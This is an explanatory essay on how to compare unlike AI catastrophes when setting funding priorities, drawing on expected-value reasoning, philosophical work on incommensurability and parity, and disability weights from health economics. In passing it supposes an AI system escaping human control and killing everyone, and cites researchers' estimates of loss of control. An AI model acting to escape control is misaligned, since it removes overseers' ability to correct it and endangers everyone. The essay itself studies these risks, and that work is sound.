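# Comparing unlike catastrophes when setting priorities among AI risks

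## Four kinds of AI catastrophe and why they are hard to compare

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause several kinds of catastrophe, and the people trying to prevent them have limited money, staff and political attention. Governments, charities and AI companies set priorities among these risks when they decide where the next dollar or researcher should go. The harms they must compare have very little in common. For example, one possible catastrophe would kill everyone, while another would leave everyone alive and healthy under a government that nobody could remove.

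Most of what people fear from AI falls into four categories. Extinction could happen if an AI system that had escaped human control, or a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen, killed everyone. Entrenched oppression could follow if a ruling group used AI to watch and police a population so thoroughly that no election, revolt or coup could remove that group from power. Mass suffering could arise if companies or states created huge numbers of digital minds able to feel pain and made them work in terrible conditions. Diffuse harm could occur if AI products left billions of people slightly worse off, for example through lost privacy or unreliable information, without seriously injuring any of them.

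*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter that surveys the field, describes versions of all four but sorts risks mainly by cause: people who misuse AI, AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, and damage that builds up as AI enters economies and institutions. The same cause can lead to more than one of the four outcomes, and the outcomes can overlap. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues that mass unemployment and extinction are basically one issue and would probably happen together. If so, some of the money spent on preventing one also helps prevent the other, though the two still need to be compared in cases where one could happen without the other.

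### Four simplified scenarios

Four imaginary cases, one for each kind of catastrophe, give the comparison something definite to work on:

- Extinction scenario: all 8 billion people die at once, each losing 40 years of life on average.
- Oppression scenario: 8 billion people at any time live for 300 years under a regime no one can remove, with normal health and lifespans.
- Suffering scenario: 1 billion sentient beings at any time are in severe pain for 300 years while everyone else lives well.
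- Diffuse-harm scenario: 6 billion people at any time lose 2% of their well-being for 50 years, and no one dies.

In the second case the regime lasts 300 years. The people under it die at ordinary ages, and others take their place. None of the figures is a forecast. The cases are simple so that a reader can follow the arithmetic, and each contains only one kind of harm. A real catastrophe would almost certainly contain more than one, and a regime that nobody could remove, for example, would probably also torture people.

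Even in this simplified form, the cases differ in at least four ways. The first is who suffers the harm: everyone alive, everyone under a regime, a minority of sentient beings who may not be human, or most of the world's population. The second is gravity, which ranges from death down to a loss that a person might never notice. The third is duration, since extinction happens in a moment while the other three cases go on for decades or centuries. The fourth is whether the victims exist yet. Everyone who dies in the Extinction scenario is alive today, but most of the people in the Oppression scenario, which lasts 300 years, have not been born, and the victims in the Suffering scenario could be kinds of minds that nobody has built.

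The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early attempt to classify such risks in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted them by scope, the size of the group at risk, and by intensity, how badly each member of the group would fare. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. At the local level, a recession is endurable and a genocide is terminal. At the global level, the thinning of the ozone layer is endurable, and terminal risks are existential. A later version of the grid, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, extends the scope to nearly all future generations and has three grades of severity: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. "Crushing" covers both death and a permanent, drastic fall in the quality of life. Extinction and lifelong agony therefore get the same grade, and a harsh enough dictatorship might get it too. The grid shows that harms vary in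 both scope and severity, but it gives no way to weigh one against the other, so it cannot be used to decide whether an imperceptible harm to every future generation is worse than a crushing harm to one town.

### Badness, probability and tractability

Arguments about AI risk often run three questions together: how bad an outcome would be, how likely it is, and how much an extra unit of effort would reduce it. The last of these is tractability. A simple formula keeps them apart:

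priority = badness × reduction in probability per unit of effort

Suppose catastrophe A has a badness of 100 and catastrophe B a badness of 20, on some scale that fits both. An extra million dollars would lower the probability of A by 1 in 10,000 or the probability of B by 1 in 1,000. The priority of A is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, and the priority of B is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02. The money does twice as much good against B, although A is five times as bad.

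The formula has no separate term for each catastrophe's probability, but that probability limits how much anyone can reduce the risk. For example, nobody can take 1 in 10,000 off a risk of 1 in 20,000. A very likely catastrophe that no one can do anything about still gets a low priority. In 2002, Bostrom similarly counted a risk as more serious, other things equal, if its probability is substantial and human action can change it.

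Charities and career advisers use a more detailed version of the formula. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, breaks the good done by an extra dollar into scale, solvability and neglectedness. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the three terms and calls the first two "importance" and "tractability". Importance is the benefit per percent of the problem solved, tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percent increase in resources per extra dollar. Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves benefit per dollar. Neglectedness matters because an extra million dollars is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million a year but a 0.1% increase for one that spends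 $1 billion.

Badness is the main subject here, and it can decide the priority by itself. In the example, changing A's badness to 300 would make its priority 0.03, and the money should then go to A. A takes priority once it is more than ten times as bad as B. Such a ratio is an exchange rate, meaning how much of one kind of harm someone treats as equal to a given amount of another. A health economist can at least try to estimate it for two diseases, but it is far from obvious what one would measure to compare extinction with permanent dictatorship.

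### Well-being, expected value and two kinds of scale

The usual proposal is to measure well-being. Philosophers use the word to mean what is ultimately good for a person, or how well that person's life is going for them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Health is only part of it. Well-being can also be negative, since a life of permanent, terrible agony may be worse for the person than no life at all. This matters when comparing death with suffering, because death ends a person's well-being, while agony can push it below zero.

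Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists of. Hedonists hold that it is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The choice of theory affects how bad the Oppression scenario seems. If the regime keeps its subjects contented, a hedonist will find little harm in it. A desire theorist will count it as a harm whenever subjects want to choose their own rulers and can't, and an objective-list theorist can count the loss of freedom as a harm in itself.

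Even people who agree on hedonism may disagree about how to compare catastrophes. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, measured an experience by its intensity and duration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul in heaven who can choose either a fulfilling human life of eighty years or the life of an oyster, with very faint pleasures, for as long as the soul likes. On Bentham's view, a long enough oyster life must be the better choice. Some people accept this conclusion, but many would refuse the oyster life at any length. Anyone who multiplies how bad a harm is by how long it lasts is relying on Bentham's view, perhaps without noticing.

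Setting priorities under uncertainty generally requires a cardinal scale of badness, which shows how large the differences between outcomes are, like the finishing times in a race. An ordinal scale gives only their order, like the finishing places. The size of the differences matters because priorities depend on expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. For example, a 10% chance of losing 50 units is an expected loss of 5 units. Now suppose a funder can remove either a 10% chance of one catastrophe or a 5% chance of another, and knows only that the second catastrophe is worse. The funder can't tell which choice is better without knowing how much worse it is. If the second is three times as bad as the first, removing the second risk is better, but if it is one and a half times as bad, removing the first is better.

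Maximising expected value in this sense is the orthodox rule in decision theory, where the values are called utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists as the theory's first component a function that assigns a real number to every consequence. Such a function cannot represent incommensurable goods, where neither of two things is better and they are not equally good. The entry counts these among four major challenges to the theory. Two of the others are unbounded value and imprecise probabilities, and AI catastrophes plausibly involve both.

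### Why every budget contains a ranking

Comparing the four kinds of catastrophe is hard, but funders do it implicitly whenever they decide where to spend money. In the first example, a million dollars reduces the probability of B ten times as much as that of A. A foundation that spends its next million on A acts as if A were at least ten times as bad. Splitting the money evenly also implies a comparison, because it treats the next dollar as equally useful against either risk. Spending nothing on a risk treats it as a lower priority than every risk that received money.

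This argument is weaker than it may seem. Budgets are only loose evidence of how bad anyone thinks each catastrophe would be, because they also reflect what donors will pay for, what staff know how to do and a wish to hedge. Having to choose also does not show that one choice is correct. A person who must pick between two careers will pick one even if neither is better. A funder still has to act as though some exchange rate held, and others can criticise that rate more easily if it is written down.

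80,000 Hours has published explicit trade-offs between different kinds of outcome. At one level of its scoring table, a 0.1% cut in the risk of extinction counts the same as adding $10 trillion a year to world output, adding $300 billion to the incomes of the poorest two billion people, or saving 100 million years of healthy life every year. This makes a dollar for the very poor worth about 33 dollars of general economic output. The organisation calls the trade-offs between columns "extremely uncertain", says they are based on its own judgement, and warns that the scales do not fully reflect its current thinking. The table has no columns for oppression or suffering. The heading of the extinction column adds "or increase in the expected value of the future", so a permanent dictatorship could be scored there, but readers would have to work out the conversion themselves.

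Others rank the risks without numbers. A January 2026 essay from Imagining the Digital Future, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, reasons that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". That is hard to dispute for benefits to later generations, but it does not follow for relieving pain before extinction, or for a future in which humanity survives amid vast suffering. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports some critics' complaint that talk of extinction draws attention from discrimination, privacy and labour rights, where AI already does harm. The two sides disagree partly about how probable the outcomes are and partly about how bad they are, and they seldom separate the two questions.

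### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two colleagues who backed the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Marks, a safety researcher writing in a personal capacity, said more broadly that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

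In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that named only extinction as the risk from AI (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). That autumn a survey of AI researchers asked for the probability of a broader outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (Grace et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Readers can't tell how much of the 5% was for extinction, because a respondent who thought extinction nearly impossible and disempowerment fairly likely could give the same figure as one who thought the reverse.

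The percentages in the news that September had the same defect. They were estimates of different outcomes, which may not be equally bad, though they look like rival estimates of one outcome when listed together. Hubinger's figure was for the death of all humans. Paul Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) gives a 4% risk over one year, and 15% over three, of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", after which "most people could die". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

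In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) asks "what outcomes are *similarly* bad to human extinction?" Benthall, who builds software for modelling societies of people and machines, treats risk as the product of hazard (the probability of the damaging event), exposure (the value of what could be lost) and vulnerability (how susceptible that thing is to the event). The exposure for extinction is at most every human life from some date in the next decade until the sun burns out. An AI that dominated humanity without killing it would threaten "a different Exposure".

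Benthall doubts most arguments for extinction by AI, holding that the direct hazards are engineered viruses and nuclear weapons, and leaves open whether the two kinds of catastrophe are similarly bad. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% needs an answer just as much. One kind threatens lives and the other threatens control over lives, and multiplying each loss by its probability does not put them in a common unit.

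The vagueness of Marks's phrase may do no harm in a public warning. If every outcome it could cover is bad enough to justify slowing down, nobody needs to know which is worst. But people have to compare the outcomes when they set a budget or consider a policy that lowers one risk while raising another. For example, putting all advanced AI development under a single government might make extinction less likely and an unremovable regime more likely. To judge that policy, people have to decide how large a rise in the second risk would offset a given fall in the first.

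## What it means for two harms to be incommensurable

Anyone who asks how large a rise in the risk of an unremovable regime would offset a given fall in the risk of extinction assumes that the question has an answer. Some philosophers doubt this. They think two harms can differ in such a way that neither is worse, yet they are not equally bad. Others think that one harm is always worse or the two are equally bad, and that when we can't tell which, the reason is ignorance or loose language.

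"Incommensurable" literally means lacking a common measure. The Pythagoreans, a Greek school of the sixth century BC, found that no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of a square's diagonal relative to its side. The diagonal is still longer than the side. In the same way, two harms may share no unit although one is worse. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, therefore uses "incommensurable" only for the lack of a shared unit, and treats the failure of comparison as a separate and more important matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh revised in 2025, gives the word a stronger sense and separates it from three related terms. Applied to harms, the four are:

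- Incommensurable: neither harm is worse than the other, and they are not equally bad.
- Incomparable: no positive value relation holds between the harms. A positive relation describes how two things stand to each other, as "worse than" does and "not worse than" does not.
- On a par: the harms are comparable, but neither is worse and they are not equally bad. Chang proposed this as a fourth relation beside better, worse and equally good.
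- Noncomparable: the standard of comparison does not apply to the things at all. For example, the number four and the colour blue are noncomparable in tastiness.

If better, worse and equally good are the only positive relations, every incommensurable pair is also incomparable. But if some pairs stand in a fourth positive relation, parity, those pairs are incommensurable yet comparable.

A comparison also has to be made in some particular respect, which philosophers call the covering consideration. The Extinction scenario is worse than the Oppression scenario in the number of people it kills, but less bad in the number of years people spend without political freedom. Comparing the scenarios in either of these respects is not hard, but comparing how bad they are overall is.

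### Trumping and discontinuity

The philosopher James Griffin used "incommensurable" more loosely, for two cases in which values can be ranked. One value trumps another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. Two values are discontinuous if enough of one is worth more than any amount of the other. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, illustrates both by comparing the use of one's limbs with eating chocolate. If the use of limbs trumps eating chocolate, even the use of a little finger is worth more than all the chocolate anyone could eat. If the two values are discontinuous, there is a threshold, perhaps the use of a big toe. No amount of chocolate outweighs anything above the threshold, but a very large amount could outweigh something below it.

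Someone who calls preventing extinction an overriding priority may mean that the Extinction scenario is worse than any amount of lost privacy. This view, called discontinuity, is a very confident ranking, whereas incommensurability would leave a funder with no ranking. People confuse the two because "you can't compare a life with convenience" can express either. Discontinuity even allows a cardinal scale. For example, the badness of lost privacy could approach a ceiling of 10 as more people suffered it, while the Extinction scenario scored 100.

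### The small improvement argument

The best-known argument for incommensurability uses an example that Joseph Raz published in 1986. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or a successful career as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. The careers might then be equally good, but a small change makes this doubtful. Suppose the clarinettist's salary rises by ten dollars. The new musical career is better than the old one, yet few people would conclude that it is now better than the legal career. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), give the general form:

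1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

It follows that A and B are not equally good. If two suitcases weigh the same, anything heavier than one is heavier than the other. Likewise, if the two careers were equally good, any career better than one would be better than the other. The reasoning is valid, but it proves nothing without an example in which all three premises are true.

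The Extinction and Oppression scenarios may be such an example. Suppose someone thinks that neither is worse, and then imagines that the regime lasts 299 years instead of 300. The shorter regime is less bad because it spares 8 billion people a year of oppression. If extinction now seems worse, the original scenarios may have been equally bad, but if neither seems worse even after this change, the original scenarios were not equally bad.

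For a person with an exact exchange rate between the two harms, the one year would settle which scenario is worse. Extinction destroys 8 billion × 40 = 320 billion years of life, and people spend 8 billion × 300 = 2.4 trillion years under the regime. If a year under the regime were exactly two-fifteenths as bad as a lost year of life, and nothing else counted, the scenarios would be equally bad, and a single year's difference would make one worse than the other. Hardly anyone has such an exact rate in mind.

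Many people will reject the first premise because one scenario seems plainly worse to them. They can change the length of the regime until neither seems worse, then repeat the test. For example, someone who is sure that extinction is worse than 300 years of oppression may be unsure about 3,000 years. The test fails for anyone who thinks extinction is worse than oppression of any length, because they can always rank the two.

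### Ignorance and ordinary language

One reply is that one of the harms is worse but people can't tell which. Similarly, someone who can't tell which of two distant mountains is taller still can't tell after imagining one of them a metre lower, even though both have a definite height. Much about a future dictatorship is unknown, such as how it would treat dissidents, but the doubt remains even in the simplified scenarios, which fix most of the relevant facts. Andersson and Herlitz argue that ignorance does not explain the standard examples, since no amount of study or expert advice would show whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the better artist. Their argument is not conclusive, because there could be facts about value that no study could uncover, but a funder could not use such facts to set priorities.

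*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) argues from the logic of ordinary language that incommensurability is impossible. Its principle, Comparability, covers all comparative expressions, from "taller" to "worse". If such an expression applies to two things at all, one of them must have at least as much of the relevant quality as the other. The requirement that the expression apply to both things excludes only absurd cases, such as asking how blue the number five is.

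Their main evidence is that people accept certain inferences without hesitation. Anyone who hears that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's will infer that Kyle's is better. If the papers could be incommensurable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. The same inference works for harms. If a dictatorship would not be as bad as extinction, extinction would be worse. People don't reason this way about other relations, such as being part of something. Nobody who hears that a carburettor is not part of a computer infers that the computer is part of the carburettor.

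An opponent could say that people generalise too quickly from everyday cases, in which one thing is usually better than the other. Dorr and colleagues answer that a generalisation can hold in most cases without making the inference seem valid. Most food is not pecan pie, but nobody thinks that "this is food" implies "this is not a pecan pie". Risberg and Carlsson's *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) responds to a separate set of arguments by Dorr and colleagues, which start from the principle that if x is good and y is not, x is better than y.

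Even if the linguistic case for comparability succeeds, it is little help in setting priorities, because it implies that one of the two scenarios is at least as bad as the other but not which one. Dorr and colleagues think that apparent failures of comparability are borderline cases of vague words, so a funder who accepts their view still has to decide what to do when it is vague which scenario is worse.

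### Vagueness

John Broome holds that "better" and "worse" are vague in the same way as "bald", and that all apparent incommensurability of value is vagueness. Some men are clearly bald, others clearly are not, and counting hairs does not settle the cases in between. In his chapter of the volume by Andersson and Herlitz, he treats a vague word as a package of precise meanings, or "sharpenings". A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening.

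Suppose that on one sharpening of "worse", oppression becomes worse than extinction once it lasts more than 200 years, on another the threshold is 900 years, and the rest fall in between. A 300-year regime is then worse than extinction on some sharpenings and less bad on others, so neither harm is definitely worse. Shortening the regime by a year barely changes this, which explains why a small improvement doesn't settle which harm is worse. If the two harms were truly incommensurable, it would be false that either is worse and false that they are equally bad. On Broome's view, none of these statements is definitely true or definitely false.

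In 1997 Broome defended this view with what he called the collapsing principle. Applied to harms, the principle is that if extinction is definitely not worse than the regime, but it is unsettled whether the regime is worse than extinction, then the regime is definitely worse. If extinction were definitely incommensurable with any regime lasting between 250 and 700 years, then for regimes slightly longer than 700 years, extinction would still definitely not be worse, but it would be unclear whether the regime was. Under the collapsing principle, all of these slightly longer regimes would definitely be worse than extinction, so the range would need a perfectly sharp edge. "Worse" is too vague to have such an edge, so Broome concluded that no such range exists.

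The collapsing principle has counterexamples. Dorr and colleagues imagine people soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, at a point when it is unsettled whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, and it is unsettled whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The collapsing principle then implies that the statue is heavier, so at least some of the crown is already part of it. But the same reasoning implies that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue, so some of the crown is not part of it. The principle therefore implies that only some of the crown is part of the statue, which is clearly wrong.

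The philosopher Luke Elson gives a counterexample to the collapsing principle. A traveller prefers large countries to others, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland and definitely worse than China, so France would have to be both large and not large. Broome accepts the example, but thinks that it depends on a contrived property and that the principle may hold in common cases.

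Broome now puts more weight on the fact that harms get worse gradually. A 600-year regime is much worse than a 300-year one, yet if both were definitely incommensurable with extinction, they would seem to stand in the same relation to it. If "worse" is merely vague, the 600-year regime is worse than extinction on more sharpenings (ways of making "worse" precise), and so is closer to being definitely worse. Broome admits that this evidence is inconclusive. Vagueness is still the simplest explanation, because "worse" is vague on anyone's account and vagueness can explain the small improvement cases without a new value relation. But without the collapsing principle, this argument does not rule out true incommensurability.

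### Rough equality and parity

Derek Parfit thought two things could be roughly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of two poets and a novelist who compete for a literary prize. Neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First Poet but need not be better than the Novelist, because comparisons between poets and novelists are inherently rough. Parfit held that this roughness is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts", and denied that it came from vague words or missing knowledge.

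Parfit said the same of two painful ordeals that differ greatly in length and intensity, which matters for the Suffering scenario. There may be no exact number of years of moderate pain that is as bad as 300 years of severe pain. Chang suggests that an imprecise comparison might be a rough range of exact values. For example, someone might judge extinction to be between half and three times as bad as the regime.

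Chang's own proposal is parity. She thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, even though neither was more creative than the other and their fields were too different for them to be equally creative. Elson (2014) lays out Chang's "chaining argument" for this view in *Heaps and Chains*. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and awful sculptor, so the two are comparable. A series of imagined sculptors, each slightly better than the last in a single respect, runs from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Chang holds that such a small difference cannot make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations (more, less or equally creative) holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, there must be a fourth, which Chang calls parity.

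The argument also applies to catastrophes. A worldwide dictatorship that lasts one day is clearly less bad than extinction. Adding one day about 110,000 times produces a dictatorship of 300 years. If adding a single day can never make the two harms incomparable, the 300-year dictatorship is comparable with extinction too.

Elson objects that the chaining argument looks like a sorites, the paradox of the heap. A person with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes anyone rich, so it seems to follow that a person with £1 million is not rich. The mistake is hard to spot because "rich" has no sharp boundary. If "comparable with Mozart" has no sharp boundary either, the chaining argument is most plausibly a sorites. If it does have one, comparability ends at some particular sculptor, and Chang simply assumes that it does not. Andersson, in *Parity and comparability* (2016), likewise objects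 that the premise could beg the question. Elson concedes that this does not show that parity is false. Everyone knows that a millionaire is rich, so the argument about money must contain a mistake, but nobody can take it for granted that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

### Grave harms and trivial harms

Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, finds a different fault in the chaining argument. Career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, career B scores 5 and 10, and career C scores 1 and 5. C is worse than B in both respects, so ranking them doesn't require weighing salary against environment. C's salary is then raised one point at a time until C is identical to A. Once its salary passes 5, C pays better than B but has a worse environment, and ranking the two requires a trade-off. The earlier comparison does not show that this trade-off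 is possible.

Chang restricts her premise to pairs that already involve a trade-off. Boot replies that the trade-off can be merely nominal. If C pays a few cents more than B but has a much worse environment, people can ignore the cents. The one-day dictatorship is arguably similar, because a day without political freedom matters so little next to everyone's death that nobody has to weigh freedom against life to see which is worse.

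Chang points out that even if two values are incomparable in the abstract, a very good ("notable") instance of one is plausibly comparable with a very poor ("nominal") instance of the other. The same goes for harms. The death of everyone is plainly worse than a week's curfew in one town, and 300 years of worldwide oppression is plainly worse than one person dying a day early. Loss of life and loss of liberty can therefore be compared in at least some cases, and any claim that they are incommensurable has to allow for this.

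In difficult cases, according to Boot's *Problems of Incommensurability* (2017), the values have no common unit, neither is definitely more important than the other, and the differences at stake are significant. Boot's main example is a health budget that can pay to treat 500 of 1,000 patients. Half of the patients have a serious form of a disease and would each gain the equivalent of one year in full health. The other half have a milder form and would each gain two. Treating the first group meets the greater need, while treating the second produces 1,000 healthy years instead of 500. A common unit for health does not settle the choice, because how much patients need treatment differs from how much they would gain from it.

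The Extinction, Oppression and Suffering scenarios are all grave enough that comparing them with one another is difficult in this way. The Diffuse-harm scenario is less clear, because each person's loss is small and philosophers disagree about whether small losses add up to a grave one.

### What to do about a missing ranking

When someone can't rank two catastrophes, what they should do next depends on why. If they know too little, they should gather evidence. For example, research on how people fared under long dictatorships could show how much the subjects of a permanent one would suffer. But if two people agree on every fact about a permanent dictatorship and still can't rank it against extinction, more facts about it are unlikely to help.

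If two harms are hard to rank because "worse" is vague, the people comparing them need to define it more precisely. A foundation could define "worse" as a greater loss of well-being to people alive today. Extinction would then probably be worse than a 300-year oppressive regime, since most of the regime's victims have not been born. Counting those future victims could reverse the ranking. Choosing one definition because it gives a clear answer would hide a disagreement about values, so it is safer to try several reasonable definitions and see whether the ranking changes.

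If the harms are roughly equal, on a par or incomparable, neither evidence nor a better definition will produce an exact ranking, and it is more honest to accept a gap in the ranking. It would then be a mistake to say that extinction is exactly 1.4 times as bad as the regime, although a range might be defensible if the harms are roughly equal. Other comparisons can still be clear, since both catastrophes are far worse than a week's curfew in one town. Chang believes that people can justify a choice between options that are on a par but not between incomparable ones, while Boot argues that reasons leave the final choice equally open in both cases.

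## How disability weights put different illnesses on one scale

Health researchers have used a single number to compare very different harms since the 1970s. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury, adds together harms as different as migraine, blindness and early death. Its unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), one year of healthy life lost through early death or poor health. Setting an exchange rate between extinction and a harm that kills nobody is a similar problem on a larger scale.

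The formula has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Years of life lost = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death

Years lived with disability = people affected × duration in years × disability weight

A disability weight is a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (a loss equal to death). Suppose one person dies with 45 years of life remaining, and another has severe depression for ten years. The 2010 Global Burden of Disease study gave severe depression a weight of 0.655. The death counts as 45 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) and the depression as 10 × 0.655 = 6.55, so the death is about as bad as seven people each having severe depression for ten years.

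For remaining life expectancy, the study uses the longest recorded in any country for people of that age. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, point out that local figures would make the same death count for less in a poor country. Statisticians can look up life expectancies, but researchers have to ask people to get a number for how bad depression is compared with death.

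### Which person is healthier?

Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) measured weights for 220 health states in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*. With the help of disease experts, they described each state briefly in everyday words, covering its main symptoms and what it makes hard to do. Most descriptions left out the cause.

The researchers surveyed 13,902 adults in households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people online. A computer picked two health states at random, and the respondent read about two imaginary people, one in each state, and chose the healthier one. Household respondents did this 15 times each and compared only conditions that could last a lifetime, so that they would not confuse a condition's severity with its duration.

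The researchers asked about health rather than well-being, partly because they expected people in different societies to agree more about health. For example, the same illness can do much more damage to someone's life in a country without health insurance. Broader units, such as the WELLBY, which counts points of life satisfaction, are meant to include such effects.

### Turning choices into distances

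Each answer only ranks two health states, but DALYs need a cardinal scale. The researchers derived one from how much respondents disagreed. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) explain in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* that respondents tend to disagree about which of two similar losses of health is worse, and to agree when the losses are very different.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had turned this idea into a model in 1927. Each time someone judges a health state, the value they perceive is the state's underlying value plus a random error, which follows the normal distribution (the bell curve). The chance that people judge state A healthier than state B is then:

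P(A healthier than B) = Φ(value of A − value of B)

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number, and the unit is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. If respondents split evenly, the states have the same value. If 84% pick A over B, the two states lie about one unit apart, and if 98% do, about two units. So if 84% pick A over B and 84% pick B over C, A and C should be about two units apart, and about 98% of people should pick A over C. Probit regression finds the values that best fit all 379,492 choices in this study.

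The model treats disagreement as a sign that two states are close. But people may also disagree because a description is confusing, and random answers would make two very different states look similar.

*A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* explains that choices depend on differences in value, not absolute levels. This further limits the regression, which can show how far migraine is from blindness but not how far either is from death.

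### Linking the scale to death

To make that link, Salomon and colleagues asked some of the online respondents a second kind of question, about 30 of the 220 states. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) describe the version they reused in Europe in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*. Respondents compare two health programmes. One prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly. The other prevented between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting an illness that does not kill but causes lifelong health problems. Respondents choose the programme that did more good overall. If on average they find 1,000 deaths as bad as 2,000 cases of the non-fatal illness, they judge each case half as bad as a death, and the weight is 0.5. If it takes 10,000 cases to match 1,000 deaths, the weight is 0.1.

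For these 30 states the researchers now had both a position from the paired comparisons and an approximate weight. They fitted a straight line relating the position to the logit of the weight, ln(w / (1 − w)), and used it to convert the positions of all 220 states into weights. The logit spreads out small weights, which makes mild conditions easier to tell apart. The logits of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 are 0, about −2.2 and about −4.6, so the drop from 0.1 to 0.01 is about as large on this scale as the drop from 0.5 to 0.1.

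Converting a logit back always gives a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is equivalent to death, so no health state can get a weight worse than death's, even if respondents think it is worse.

The table gives five of the Salomon and colleagues results. The last column is 1 divided by the weight.

| Health state | Disability weight (95% uncertainty interval) | Years in this state equal to one lost year of life |
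|---|---|---|
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.756 (0.571–0.894) | 1.3 |
| Severe depression | 0.655 (0.469–0.816) | 1.5 |
| Migraine | 0.433 (0.287–0.593) | 2.3 |
| Blindness | 0.195 (0.132–0.272) | 5.1 |
| Mild anaemia | 0.005 (0.002–0.011) | 200 |

Acute schizophrenia had the highest weight. About a quarter of the states had weights below 0.05, so it takes more than 20 years in any of them to equal one lost year of life. The uncertainty intervals are wide, especially for mild conditions. One lost year of life could equal anywhere from about 90 to 500 years with mild anaemia.

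### Why agreement on the order is not enough

The surveys agreed closely. Each survey's results correlated with the pooled data at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. Salomon and colleagues took this as strong evidence against the common belief that judgements about disability vary widely between cultures.

The high correlation is good evidence that people in different countries rank illnesses similarly. But the household surveys left out the questions about life-saving programmes, so, as the researchers acknowledge, they could not show whether people in different countries make the same trade-offs between illness and death. A high correlation can't show this either, because if every weight in one country were exactly half the weight in another, the correlation would be perfect, but it would take twice as many cases of depression in the first country to equal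 a death.

Something similar happened in South Korea. Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, used the same 220 states and linked them to death in different ways. One method added "being dead" and "full health" to the states in the paired comparisons. Another used the questions about health programmes. Both drew on the same pool of paired comparisons, and both sets of weights had a correlation of about 0.8 with the global ones. Yet the weights themselves were very different:

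| Health state | Global study, 2010 | Korea, "being dead" among the states | Korea, health programme questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe depression | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.391 |
| Blindness | 0.195 | 0.708 | 0.371 |
| Mild anaemia | 0.005 | 0.123 | 0.236 |

With the Korean weights, a death that takes away 45 years of life counts as much as ten years of severe depression for about five people by one method, and for more than eleven by the other. The estimates differ even more for mild conditions. One lost year of life counts as much as 200 years of mild anaemia in the global study, but only eight or four in the Korean study, depending on the method.

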